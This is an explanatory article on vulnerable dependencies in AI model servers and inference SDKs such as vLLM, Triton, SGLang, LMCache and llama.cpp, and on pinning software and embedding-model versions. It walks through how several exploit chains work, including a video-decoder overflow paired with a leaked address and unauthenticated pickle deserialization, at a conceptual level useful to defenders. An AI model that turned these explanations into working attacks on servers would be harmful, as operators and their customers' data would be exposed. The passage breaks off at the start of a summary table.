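# Vulnerable dependencies in model servers and inference SDKs, and the pinning of embedding model versions

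## What runs when a model is served

A model server, also called an inference server or inference engine, is a program that loads a trained AI model and answers requests to it over a network. Examples include vLLM, SGLang, LMDeploy and NVIDIA's Triton. An application often reaches a model server through an inference SDK, a library or gateway that handles its calls to models. Much of the code in both servers and SDKs comes from other projects. For example, the developers of a model server write the part that schedules work on the graphics processors (GPUs), but they take the web framework, the image decoders and much of the mathematical code from elsewhere. A program's dependencies are the other software it needs to run, and a flaw in one can let an outsider read data or take over the machine.

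The model is a dependency too. Many search systems rely on an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, and changing that model can change the search results without causing an error. Security flaws call for quick updates, but to keep search results stable, the version should change only when somebody has decided to change it.

### One request, there and back

Suppose a customer of a heating company photographs a boiler and asks the company's support assistant what the flashing light means. The application passes the photograph and question to its inference SDK. LiteLLM is a common choice, and enterprises use it to connect their applications to providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Palmer's *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (2026). The SDK puts the request into the format the model's server accepts, attaches an access key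 and sends it over HTTP. In this example, the company runs its own model on vLLM, which takes requests in OpenAI's format.

vLLM divides the work among several processes, which vLLM's *Architecture Overview* sets out. The API server process comes first. In it a web framework, FastAPI, receives the request. A tokenizer then cuts the question into short pieces of text, called tokens, and replaces each with a number. An image decoder, Pillow, unpacks the compressed photograph into pixels; for a video, OpenCV would do the job. If the message held a link in place of the photograph, the server would first download the file. At this point the model has computed nothing, yet the server has already parsed a web request, a text and an image file, all of them from a stranger.

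The API server process passes the prepared input to the engine core process, where a scheduler decides which requests to compute at each step. The engine core also manages the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the whole text doesn't have to be recomputed for every new token. It sends the work to the worker processes, one for each GPU. Each worker loads its share of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, when the server starts. It then runs the model's arithmetic through PyTorch and more specialised GPU libraries such as FlashInfer. A machine with four GPUs sharing one model runs six processes: an API server, an engine core and four workers. Eight GPUs running four copies of a model need 17 processes.

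The weights are by far the largest part. A model with 405 billion weights takes up roughly 810 gigabytes, and vLLM's developers describe splitting it across 16 GPUs so that each loads about 50 gigabytes. The weight files come from a model repository, which also holds the model's configuration, its tokenizer and sometimes Python code. The workers produce the answer token by token, and the server turns the tokens into text, which streams through the SDK to the customer.

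These processes handle many customers' requests at once, which creates faults that would never appear with a single request. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that sends overlapping but valid requests to vLLM and SGLang and checks for anomalies. It found 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the developers have confirmed 10. In one case, stale cache data from one request led the model to give a confident but wrong answer to another. In another case, a single kind of request multiplied other users' wait for their first token by 1,361 and then stalled them completely, without the server reporting an error.

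Most published flaws look more familiar. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub security notices about packages for language models. Code injection was the most frequent weakness, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data), with 22 each. The study found no weakness peculiar to language models. However, it covered only flaws that had already been found and reported, and Zhao and colleagues argue that conventional tests do not exercise the timing and overlap of requests.

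### Three layers of dependency

vLLM (2026) lists 69 packages that an installer must fetch for version 0.21.0, released in May 2026. The list includes FastAPI but not Starlette, a smaller web framework that is also installed every time because FastAPI needs it. Starlette is therefore a transitive dependency (a dependency of a dependency), and anyone who reads only the declared list will miss it. NVIDIA's *Package Index*, which lists what is installed in one inference container (a ready-made bundle of software), includes Starlette 0.45.3, along with Pillow and a tokenizer library.

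Some dependencies are bundled inside other packages. vLLM declares OpenCV as a dependency, and OpenCV's Python package contains compiled copies of other projects' code, including FFmpeg, which decodes the video. An installer treats all this as one package. In April 2026, a vLLM contributor, rdwj (2026), described a problem with the package's copy of OpenSSL 1.1.1k, a cryptography library, in the proposal *Make opencv-python-headless an optional dependency*. On machines set up for FIPS, the US government's standard for cryptographic software, that copy failed a self-test and crashed vLLM at startup. Updating the machine's own OpenSSL would not have replaced the bundled copy. The proposal was to install OpenCV only for people who want video, but vLLM 0.21.0, released three weeks later, still required it for everyone.

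### How a flaw becomes public

A flaw in Starlette shows how a vulnerable dependency typically affects the application that uses it. A web request contains a path, which names the resource the caller wants, and a Host header, which names the site. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48710* (2026), Starlette used the path itself to choose what to run, but rebuilt the full address from the Host header without checking that header. A malformed header could make the path in the rebuilt address differ from the one requested. An application that used the rebuilt address to decide whether a caller needed permission could then check one path and serve another.

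Whoever finds such a flaw normally reports it to the maintainers, who prepare a fix and publish an advisory, a notice that describes the vulnerability, the affected versions and the remedy. The flaw also gets a public identifier, called a CVE. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-48710* (2026) records that GitHub assigned this one in May 2026 and that the fix is in Starlette 1.0.1. Scanning tools compare the affected range with the versions on a machine, so they would flag Starlette 0.45.3, the version in NVIDIA's container. Companies that build products on a package have their own versions to fix. For example, stack.watch's *Host Header Validation Bypass in Starlette* also lists Red Hat AI Inference Server 3.3 against this CVE.

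Most advisories carry a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10. The score is based on fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can work over a network, whether they need an account, and how badly the flaw harms secrecy, integrity and availability. The Starlette flaw scored 6.5, or medium. An attacker needs neither an account nor a user's help, but the scorer rated the harm to secrecy and integrity as low and found no harm to availability. X41, the research team behind the advisory, rated the flaw high under the newer CVSS 4.0, according to the security vendor Penligent. Both ratings are defensible, since the harm depends on what an application uses the check to protect.

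The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The base score doesn't show whether a flaw is reachable, meaning whether an outsider's input can get to the faulty code in a given deployment. If a server runs the vulnerable Starlette but never uses the rebuilt address to make a security decision, an attacker has nothing to bypass. Deployment matters for high scores too. A vLLM flaw that could let an attacker take over the whole server through a video link scores 9.8, but deployments without a video model are unaffected, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026).

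*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) covered 52 open models and found the greatest risk in machine learning packages, but it left to future work which flaws an attacker could exploit. A count of vulnerable packages is therefore a poor estimate of how many servers someone could break into.

Operators also get less help with severity scores than they used to. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the NVD, used to add its own score to every CVE. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the agency could not keep up, even though it processed a record of nearly 42,000 in 2025. Since April 15, 2026, it has prioritized CVEs that meet set criteria, and it no longer routinely adds its own score when the submitter has supplied one.

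The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities since 2021, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. CISA (2025) adds flaws to it on "evidence of active exploitation", whatever their score. AI software now appears there regularly. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added flaws in Starlette and LiteLLM in early September 2026. The Starlette flaw is almost certainly the one above, which attackers exploited despite its medium score. In November, CISA added a flaw in GPUStack, which runs models on clusters of GPUs, with a deadline of November 12, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 4 Exploited Flaws to KEV* (2026).

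In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to rank their fixes by how exposed the machine is, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. Agencies must fix high-risk flaws fast (within three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*) and may defer low-risk ones. These criteria are a better guide than the score alone because they include exposure, which depends on the deployment. The operator still has to work out whether the faulty code is reachable. Attackers may also be exploiting flaws that aren't in the catalogue, since CISA can list only the exploitation it knows about.

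### What an attacker gains

The worst outcome of most of these flaws is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own code on someone else's machine over a network. In August 2025 the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and publishes vulnerabilities, described a Triton flaw from the hacking contest Pwn2Own in *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. An attacker needs no login to exploit it and, by combining it with other flaws, can run code as root, the account with full rights over the system.

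The security company Wiz found a chain of flaws in Triton that began with a minor information leak and ended in complete control of the server. According to Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, an attacker with that control could steal the models, which may have been expensive to train, and read the data that passes through the server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server* gives users' personal details and financial data as examples. At the heating company, the attacker could read every customer's questions and photographs, and every answer.

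Attackers could also alter the answers. A customer who asks about a boiler light has no way to tell that the reply came from a tampered server, and an application that acts on the model's output would act on the attacker's text. Finally, Wiz mentions that attackers could gain a foothold for moving deeper into the network. They often do this with stolen credentials. A model server may hold cloud keys so that it can fetch weights from storage, and a gateway such as LiteLLM may hold keys to several model providers. With those keys, an attacker can run up bills or read stored files long after the operator has repaired the server.

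### Pins

Pinning a dependency means fixing it to one exact version, so that it changes only when someone decides to change it. The first two lines below come from vLLM's dependency list. The third is the example in *Secure installs*, a guide to pip, Python's standard installer, with the hash shortened.

```
fastapi >= 0.115.0
torch == 2.11.0
FooProject == 1.2 --hash=sha256:2cf24dba...
```

The first line allows any FastAPI version from 0.115.0 onwards, so two installations of the same vLLM version made in different months can end up with different versions of FastAPI and of Starlette, which FastAPI depends on. The second line specifies an exact version. Of vLLM's 69 declared packages, 16 have an exact version, 31 have a range, and 22, including Pillow, have no limit at all. Pinning vLLM to 0.21.0 therefore leaves most of its declared dependencies unpinned.

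The third line adds a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Pip refuses any file that doesn't match the recorded hash, whereas with only an exact version it accepts whatever file the download server offers under that number. Once one package in the list has a hash, pip by default requires one for every other package, including the transitive ones, because an attacker could slip bad code in through a package without one. The hash also has to be in the team's own file. The hash that Python's public package index sends with each download catches files damaged on the way, but anyone able to swap the file on the index could swap that hash too. A hash on OpenCV's package also covers the FFmpeg inside it, so nobody can quietly replace the decoder, but any flaw in it stays until someone changes the pin.

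### Embeddings and the vector index

An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that a model assigns to a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*: cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖). The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Dividing by the vector lengths leaves only direction to count. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and have a similarity of 0. A vector index is a stored collection of document embeddings. To search it, the system embeds the query and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The embedding model may run on the same kind of server as any other model, and vLLM supports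 several embedding models. The stored embeddings may be months old, and comparing them with the query's embedding makes sense only if the same model produced both, so the pin has to cover the model as well as the software around it.

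## vLLM: a flaw in a video decoder two layers down

On February 2, 2026, vLLM's developers published an advisory for CVE-2026-22778, a video-processing flaw with a severity score of 9.8. The flaw combines an error message that reveals a memory address with a video decoder that writes past the end of its allocated memory. The decoder is part of FFmpeg, a library bundled inside OpenCV. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the flaw affects all 18 releases from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1.

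### From a video link to FFmpeg

vLLM downloads a linked video and passes its bytes to OpenCV, whose copy of FFmpeg came from the 5.1 series, according to OSV. FFmpeg reads a great many formats. One of them is JPEG2000, an image format that a video can use for its frames. Few people would send such a video to an AI model, but vLLM's developers never had to decide whether to support it. The format came with the package.

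A decoder commonly splits a frame into three planes, one for brightness and two for colour. The eye is less sensitive to detail in colour, so many files store the colour planes at half the width and half the height. For a frame of 150 by 64 pixels, at one byte per value, the sizes are:

```
brightness plane:   150 × 64 = 9,600 bytes
each colour plane:   75 × 32 = 2,400 bytes
```

The decoder reserves a memory buffer for each plane. A JPEG2000 file can contain a table that assigns its channels to planes, and a malicious file can use that table to send the brightness data to a colour plane. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains that the decoder followed the table without checking that the data would fit. It therefore wrote 9,600 bytes into a 2,400-byte buffer, and the remaining 7,200 overwrote whatever came next in memory. For a frame of *W* by *H* pixels, the excess is *W*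 × *H* − (*W*/2 × *H*/2) bytes, or three quarters of the frame's pixel count.

FFmpeg is written mainly in C, which doesn't check for this mistake unless the programmer adds a check. Python would have raised an error. An overflow like this often only crashes the program. But the neighbouring memory can hold values that determine which code runs next, so an attacker who controls the excess bytes may be able to make the server run a command.

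The vLLM advisory is slightly confusing about where the faulty code is, because it names both FFmpeg and OpenJPEG, a separate JPEG2000 library. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* traces the overflow to an older flaw, CVE-2025-9951, which MITRE's *Remote code execution via Heap Buffer Overflow in FFmpeg JPEG2000* (2025) places in FFmpeg's own decoder. An operator who relied on the mention of OpenJPEG could have updated the wrong library.

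### An address in an error message

To turn an overflow into a working attack, an attacker usually needs to know where the program's code and data lie in memory. Operating systems make this hard with address space layout randomization (ASLR), which places code and data at different addresses each time a program starts. In vLLM's case, an attacker would have had to try about 4 billion possibilities, by the advisory's estimate, which is impractical because a wrong guess is likely to crash the server.

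The second flaw removed most of this protection. When Pillow could not identify an image, it raised an error that included the memory address of the object holding the image's data, because Python's standard description of such an object contains its address. This is harmless in a developer's private log, but vLLM sent the error text to whoever made the request. The address lay at a fairly predictable distance from the system code an attacker would want to find, which left about 8 possible locations for that code and cut the uncertainty from 32 bits to 3.

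Each fault is much less useful to an attacker without the other. The leak alone gives them a number they can't act on. Without that number, the overflow would mostly crash the server, which is a nuisance but doesn't expose anyone's data.

### Who was exposed

The full attack needed a video model, so it would not have worked against the heating company's assistant if the model accepted photographs but not video. The server might still have sent memory addresses to anyone who uploaded a broken image.

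vLLM requires no credentials by default, so anyone who could reach a server with a video model could attack it. Operators can require an API key, a secret that callers must send with each request, but this did not protect every route (an address on the server that handles one kind of request). According to OSV, the "invocations" route processed the video before checking the key. Checking the key first on every route would still have done little to protect a public assistant, because the application attaches the company's own key to each customer's request. If it forwarded a malicious customer's video link, the request would pass the check.

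Operators who couldn't update at once had few options. Red Hat found no workaround that met its standards for ease of use, wide applicability and stability. OX Security suggested switching off the video model, which works but also takes down the service. Customers of commercial products also had to wait for their vendor. According to NVD, on June 29, 2026, almost five months after the advisory, Red Hat added three more fix notices and listed version 3.3 of its AI Inference Server as affected.

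### How a "minor issue" became critical

The FFmpeg flaw was public long before anyone connected it to vLLM. According to MITRE, Google published it on September 9, 2025, with a score of 7.2 under CVSS 4.0, and by the next day CISA had noted that a proof of concept existed. Among the Linux distributions that package FFmpeg, SUSE scored it 6.5, or moderate. Debian's *CVE-2025-9951* lists it as a "Minor issue", with the repair postponed until FFmpeg's developers have fixed each older series. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) shows a fix for the 24.04 release but none for three older releases, because adapting it was "too intrusive".

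These decisions make more sense on a desktop computer, where FFmpeg mostly opens files the user has picked. A model server runs the same faulty code, but it fetches files from strangers and decodes them with nobody watching. Red Hat gave that as a reason for rating the vLLM flaw critical, along with the lack of a login requirement and the address leak, which makes the attack more reliable.

Faster fixes from the Linux distributions would not have protected vLLM. As with the bundled OpenSSL, only a new OpenCV package could replace the copy of the decoder that vLLM used.

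### Two repairs that fell short

vLLM 0.14.1 addressed both halves of the attack. It removed memory addresses from error messages, and it moved to a newer OpenCV, which OX Security describes as a fixed release. Both repairs turned out to have gaps.

The security researcher Kai Aizen found the first gap, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026) describes. vLLM's developers had written a small function that deletes addresses from a message, and they called it at four places in the code that answers requests in OpenAI's format. But five places in the code that answers requests in other formats still sent the raw error text to the caller.

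All five unprotected places appeared after the developers introduced the function on January 9, 2026. Six days later, they added support for Anthropic's message format without using the function. In March they copied the same pattern into a new route for counting tokens, and in May they left two more places unprotected when they reorganised the speech-to-text code. All five were still there on May 26.

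vLLM did have a general error handler that cleaned every message it received, which might have seemed a sufficient safety net. However, FastAPI calls that handler only for errors that a route has not dealt with itself. The new Anthropic routes caught their own errors and wrote their own replies, so the handler never ran. The speech code used a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions, and FastAPI's handlers for ordinary web requests don't cover those messages at all.

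Repairing routes one at a time protects only the routes that exist at the time. After that, the repair depends on every later contributor knowing that the function exists and why it matters, and here it failed within a week. The API key check had a similar weakness, because one route did its work before the check. Aizen recommended correcting the five places and passing all outgoing error messages through a single filter that no route could skip. He also suggested a broader search pattern, because the existing one recognised addresses only in the exact form that standard Python prints. The advisory lists versions up to 0.23.0 as affected and links to a fix.

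The second gap is in the decoder. OpenCV's Python package reached version 4.13.0.90 on January 15, 2026, and 4.13.0.92 on February 3, the day after vLLM's advisory. According to an issue on the package's GitHub page, 4.13.0.92 still contained FFmpeg 5.1, although the project's build instructions had specified FFmpeg 8.0.1 since January 6. The likely cause, according to the issue, is that the automated build system reused an old stored environment and never applied the new instructions. Vulnerability scanners found 14 unpatched CVEs in the resulting build.

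The issue demonstrates this on the package for ARM processors, reports the same for the others, and gives the bundled version as 5.1.6. Debian lists the later 5.1.7 as vulnerable to the JPEG2000 flaw, so 5.1.6 very probably is too, unless OpenCV's maintainers had patched their copy separately. If so, operators who updated vLLM and received OpenCV 4.13.0.92 would still have had a vulnerable decoder, even though the advisory treated the problem as fixed.

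This makes the incomplete error fix more serious than its medium rating. Aizen's advisory scores the leak at 5.3, which is reasonable for a leak on its own. But a video server running one of the versions in between, with that OpenCV package, may have had both halves of the original attack again. Neither notice reports a working attack on such a server. An operator who ranks flaws by score would have put the leak low on the list, and might have reached the FFmpeg flaw only a little sooner.

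In the proposal to make OpenCV optional, rdwj described a choice between a critical CVE in the older OpenCV and the startup crash on FIPS machines in version 4.13. If the issue about the build is right, some releases of 4.13 had both problems.

vLLM had briefly made an alternative decoder, PyAV, its default. A maintainer told rdwj that the project had since made PyAV optional again because of its licence, so vLLM still needed OpenCV for video. rdwj pointed out that most vLLM users serve only text and need neither.

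### Triton's talkative error

NVIDIA fixed the Triton vulnerability chain that Wiz had found (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334) on August 4, 2025, six months before the vLLM advisory. That chain also began with an error message. The fix came 81 days after Wiz reported the chain on May 15.

Triton runs each model through a backend, a component that handles models from one framework. Wiz examined the backend for models written in Python. It has two processes, one that receives requests and another that runs the model's code. They exchange data through shared memory, a region that both can read and write. Any process that knows the region's name and has the necessary rights can open it. The design is fast, but it relies on outsiders not learning that name.

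Wiz found that an oversized request could trigger an error message containing that name. Triton also lets clients register their own shared memory, so that large inputs and outputs don't have to travel over the network. The server did not check whether the name a client supplied referred to the client's memory or Triton's own. With the leaked name, an outsider could register the backend's private memory and then read and change it through ordinary requests. Because that memory also holds the messages that control the two processes, Wiz concluded that an attacker could go on to take over the server. Wiz withheld the details of that last step.

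In vLLM, the leaked address only helps an attacker aim, and the damage comes from the decoder. The leaked name in Triton works more like a password, because supplying it was enough to make the server open the memory. Hiding the name would stop the attack as described, but the attack would work again if the name leaked some other way. If the server checks who owns a region, the name no longer needs to be secret. The equivalent fix for vLLM is to repair the decoder, since a leaked address does much less harm when the buffer can't overflow.

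The chains also differ in who could repair them. NVIDIA maintains both the Triton server and its Python backend, and operators could install version 25.07 of each. vLLM's developers could sanitize their own error messages, but they depended on OpenCV's maintainers for a fix to the decoder, and OpenCV's maintainers depended on FFmpeg's.

Several Triton backends use its Python backend internally, so an operator who has never deployed a Python model may still be running it. Wiz chose to study the Python backend partly for that reason.

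### Which FFmpeg is inside the package

An operator of a video model therefore needs to know which version of FFmpeg is inside the installed OpenCV package. The operator can't tell from the version number of vLLM or OpenCV, or from a list of installed Python packages, which includes OpenCV but not FFmpeg. OpenCV's release notes for its two Python releases of early 2026 don't mention FFmpeg, and the build instructions, as the issue showed, can differ from what was built.

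The package file is the reliable evidence. Python packages of this kind are ordinary zip archives, so an operator can list their contents without installing or running anything. The person who opened the issue found the old decoder this way. The file name of FFmpeg's main library includes a number, and 59 means the FFmpeg 5 series.

That number doesn't identify the exact release, which matters here. Debian's package of FFmpeg 5.1.7 was vulnerable, while Enginsight's *CVE-2025-9951*, which reproduces Debian's data, lists 5.1.8 as fixed. The official CVE record lists every version before 8.0 as affected. A scanner that follows the record will flag Debian's fixed 5.1.8, and an operator who dismisses that false alarm could also dismiss the warning about OpenCV's 5.1.6.

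The OpenCV package contains an old copy of OpenSSL as well as an old FFmpeg. Red Hat traced the OpenSSL copy that caused the startup crashes to a build from October 2024. Pinning a newer OpenCV release may not replace either library, so the operator also has to check which versions the new package contains.

Teams that don't need video can remove the decoder. Unstructured, a document-processing project, replaced the standard OpenCV packages in its containers with its own build without FFmpeg. This eliminated 14 CVEs, and the project checked that its text recognition still worked on a real document. A server for video models would need another decoder to do the same.

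A vLLM server may have two copies of FFmpeg to keep updated. By July 2026, vLLM 0.25.1 could also decode video through TorchCodec, which uses the FFmpeg installed on the machine instead of bundling its own. An update from the Linux distribution fixes only the system copy.

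## ShadowMQ: one unsafe pattern copied between model servers

FFmpeg came to vLLM inside another package, but unsafe code also spreads when developers copy source code between projects, and dependency lists don't show those copies. In November 2025 the security company Oligo Security reported finding a pattern it called ShadowMQ in six AI projects, including software from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft. Each project accepted network messages without checking who had sent them, and read them with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle can run code when a program reads it, so anyone who could send a message to one of these servers could take over the machine.

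### Messages between processes

A model split across 16 GPUs usually needs at least two machines. In tensor parallelism, a common way to split it, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, so all the GPUs must work on the same step at the same time. One machine, the primary, coordinates the others by sending them messages.

In disaggregated serving, one group of machines processes the prompt and another generates the answer, because the two stages put different demands on the hardware. Some installations also run a separate server that stores the KV cache and shares it among several model servers. Every split adds a channel for internal messages.

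Many of these channels use ZeroMQ, a messaging library. A program opens a socket, an endpoint for network messages, and ZeroMQ handles queues, reconnections and delivery to several receivers at once. It can also authenticate the other side, but only if the programmer turns that on.

The programmer must also choose a message format. An internal message may be a Python object with nested settings, lists and arrays. To send it as plain data, the programmer has to write code to take the object apart and code to rebuild it. Pickle can do each step in one line of code for almost any object.

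It can do this because a pickle contains instructions, which the security company Corgea describes as bytecode for rebuilding objects. These instructions can import Python modules and call functions in them, and whoever writes the message chooses which ones. The receiver runs the instructions before it has an object to inspect. If a socket accepts pickles from anyone, anyone who can connect to it can run code with the server's privileges.

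Checking the object afterwards doesn't help. The model server LMDeploy tested whether each message was of the expected type, but only after pickle had finished reading it, according to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*.

### From Llama Stack to SGLang

Oligo found the pattern in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its models. Llama Stack used a function from ZeroMQ's Python library that receives a message and unpickles it. Meta fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-50050, in October 2024.

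Oligo then searched other projects and found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. The plainest evidence of copying is in SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins "Adapted from vLLM". Modular borrowed code for Max Server from both vLLM and SGLang. The sixth project was Sarathi-Serve, a research framework from Microsoft.

Oligo documents copying among vLLM, SGLang and Max Server. It first noticed the problem in Meta's Llama Stack, but its evidence doesn't establish The Hacker News's claim that the Meta flaw is the root cause of the others. The other developers may have picked the same convenient function on their own.

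The pattern kept turning up in 2026. In February it appeared in LightLLM, which read pickles from unauthenticated WebSocket connections instead of ZeroMQ, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026). It appeared in KTransformers in July, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026), and in LMDeploy in August, almost two years after Meta's fix. When a shared dependency is repaired, its users can install the new version, but when copied code is repaired, the maintainers of every other copy have to find the fault again.

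### What each repair secures

Meta replaced pickle with JSON, and Modular replaced it with msgpack, a compact binary format for the same kinds of data. Neither format has a built-in instruction to call a function, so the receiver gets only data, such as numbers, text and lists, which its own code then handles. This protection applies whoever sends the message, even if it comes from a machine in the cluster that an attacker has already taken over. But neither format identifies the sender, so a stranger who can reach the socket may still be able to send valid commands.

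NVIDIA instead fixed TensorRT-LLM by using HMAC to check the sender of each message. The sender and receiver share a secret key *k*. For a message *m*, the sender computes a short code *t* = HMAC(*k*, *m*) and sends both *m* and *t*. The receiver recomputes the code from the message it received and unpickles the message only if the two codes match. Someone without the key can't produce a valid code, and changing even one byte of a genuine message makes its code invalid.

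But a process that holds the key can sign anything, so an attacker who takes over one worker can send malicious pickles to any other process that accepts the same key. The check also protects only the channel where the developers put it. Corgea describes two more pickle flaws that NVIDIA published in TensorRT-LLM in May 2026. One was in the code for MPI, an older standard for messages between processes in a cluster. The other was in code that reads handles, small objects through which one process gives another access to model weights. For the handles, NVIDIA replaced the ordinary pickle reader with one that accepts only what is on an allowlist. The first allowlist admitted everything in PyTorch, a very large package, and NVIDIA later cut it down to the few types the handles need.

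vLLM's maintainers didn't repair the faulty code at all. The flaw, CVE-2025-30165, was in V0, the older of vLLM's two engines, and only when it used tensor parallelism across several machines. NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail* gives the maintainers' reasons: V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0, few people were likely to use this arrangement, and the fix was "fairly invasive". Oligo counts the flaw as fixed because the newer V1 engine had become the default. That is true for anyone who accepted the default, but it did nothing for an operator who had switched V0 back on.

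The records also differ on which versions are vulnerable. vLLM's own advisory, russellb's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2025), lists 0.10.0 as the patched version, but the affected range in OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) stops at 0.8.5.post1. A scanner that relies on OSV's range would not flag a server on a release between those two, even if the server still ran V0.

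SGLang tried a denylist, the reverse of NVIDIA's allowlist. Its reader, SafeUnpickler, refused objects that its developers knew to be dangerous and accepted the rest. In July 2026 CERT/CC, Carnegie Mellon University's centre for coordinating vulnerability disclosure, reported that the list was incomplete and that attackers could get past it without logging in (CVE-2026-15969). They could do so through a web route for loading LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model to a task. A denylist is hard to get right because its developers have to anticipate every harmful function in Python and in every installed package, whereas for an allowlist they only need to know what their own messages contain.

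### SGLang in 2026

SGLang's security problems that year began in March, when Orca Security published three pickle flaws. Two of them let an outsider run code on servers that exposed disaggregated serving or the generation of images and other media to the network. Antiproof had independently found one of the three and reported it to the maintainers the day before Orca's post. SGLang fixed that flaw in version 0.5.10, according to GitLab, and in April CERT/CC (2026) added the release to its note on all three.

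CERT/CC contacted the maintainers about three further flaws on April 2, got no response, and published them 46 days later, with no patch available, in *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026). One flaw was in the media-generation code, where another socket unpickled any data it received. In the second, the server accepted objects serialized with dill, an extension of pickle, if the operator had enabled a certain option. The third let a stranger write files anywhere the server had permission to write.

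On July 16, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another socket that accepted pickles without authentication. It was in the part of SGLang that keeps backups for mixture-of-experts models, whose weights consist of many specialised sub-networks. The maintainers had by then begun to move SGLang's internal messages to msgpack, but the setting that keeps pickle in use was still on by default. CERT/CC advised operators to turn it off.

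Two weeks later CERT/CC published six more flaws, again without patches. Most had little to do with pickle, except for the denylist and a flaw involving pickle inside weight files. One exposed API keys to callers when the operator had set only an administrator's key. Another let a stranger copy all the model's weights if the operator had set no keys. As of early December 2026, none of the ten flaws in the May and July notes appears to have an announced fix. The maintainers may have fixed some of them while replacing pickle, but an operator can't safely assume so.

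Replacing pickle won't solve everything either. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) describes a flaw, published in October, in which SGLang evaluated text from outside as Python code. It affects versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22. Version 0.5.10 was also the release that fixed the March flaw, so operators who updated to it in the spring removed one flaw that let outsiders run code and introduced another.

### LMCache: pickle inside msgpack

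LMCache is open-source software that speeds up servers such as vLLM by storing KV caches for reuse. It can run as a separate server that many workers share. On October 7, 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed that an attacker could run code on that server by sending it a single message (CVE-2026-105192), as The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports. The first affected version dates from October 2025, a year after Meta's fix and about a month before Oligo published its findings.

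LMCache's messages were already in msgpack, but a reviewer who checked only for that would have missed the flaw. Msgpack lets developers define extension types for data the format doesn't cover, and OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) explains that one of LMCache's extension types held a pickle. The server unpickled it while still reading the message, before checking what kind of message it was.

LMCache had no patch when JFrog disclosed the flaw. Nine days later, OffSeq listed version 0.5.6 as fixed. The developers removed pickle and added an allowlist of data types to the server. They also stopped running their official containers as root, which limits what an attacker could do with any future flaw. Because the message format changed, operators probably have to update the cache server and its workers together.

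OffSeq doesn't list authentication among the changes. That may matter, because a GitHub user had opened six other reports on LMCache the day before JFrog's disclosure, alleging among other things that anyone who can connect can read other customers' cached data. The maintainers had not confirmed these reports when The Hacker News wrote about them. If the reports are right, changing the format would not prevent this, since reading another customer's cache requires only a valid request.

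### llama.cpp: the same open channel without pickle

llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers as well as servers, has an optional RPC server that spreads one model over several machines. It is written in C and C++ and doesn't use pickle. Even so, Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports that a stranger who can reach it may be able to run code there (CVE-2026-137567).

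The fault is a missing bounds check, as in FFmpeg. Clients can ask the RPC server to copy a tensor, an array of numbers, from one place in memory to another. The server normally checks that the destination lies inside the right buffer, but it skipped the check if the destination tensor had no elements. According to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), the server also sends clients the memory addresses of its buffers on request, so an attacker doesn't need the kind of error message that leaked an address in vLLM.

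llama.cpp's developers had made a similar mistake before. In an earlier flaw, which NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes, the server skipped all bounds checks if one field of a tensor was zero. They fixed that in build b8492. The newer flaw entered the code almost 3,000 builds later, in b11450, and they fixed it in b12658 on November 24, 2026, two days before its disclosure. Between the two, they repaired a third fault in the RPC server, in which it went on using memory that it had already released, according to Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026).

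Of the repairs to pickle, only a keyed check like NVIDIA's would have protected against these flaws, because it would have kept out anyone without the key regardless of the underlying flaw. The RPC server has no built-in authentication.

The table gives the state of the main flaws in early December 2026.

| Software | Flaw | Repair | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | JSON | October 2024 |
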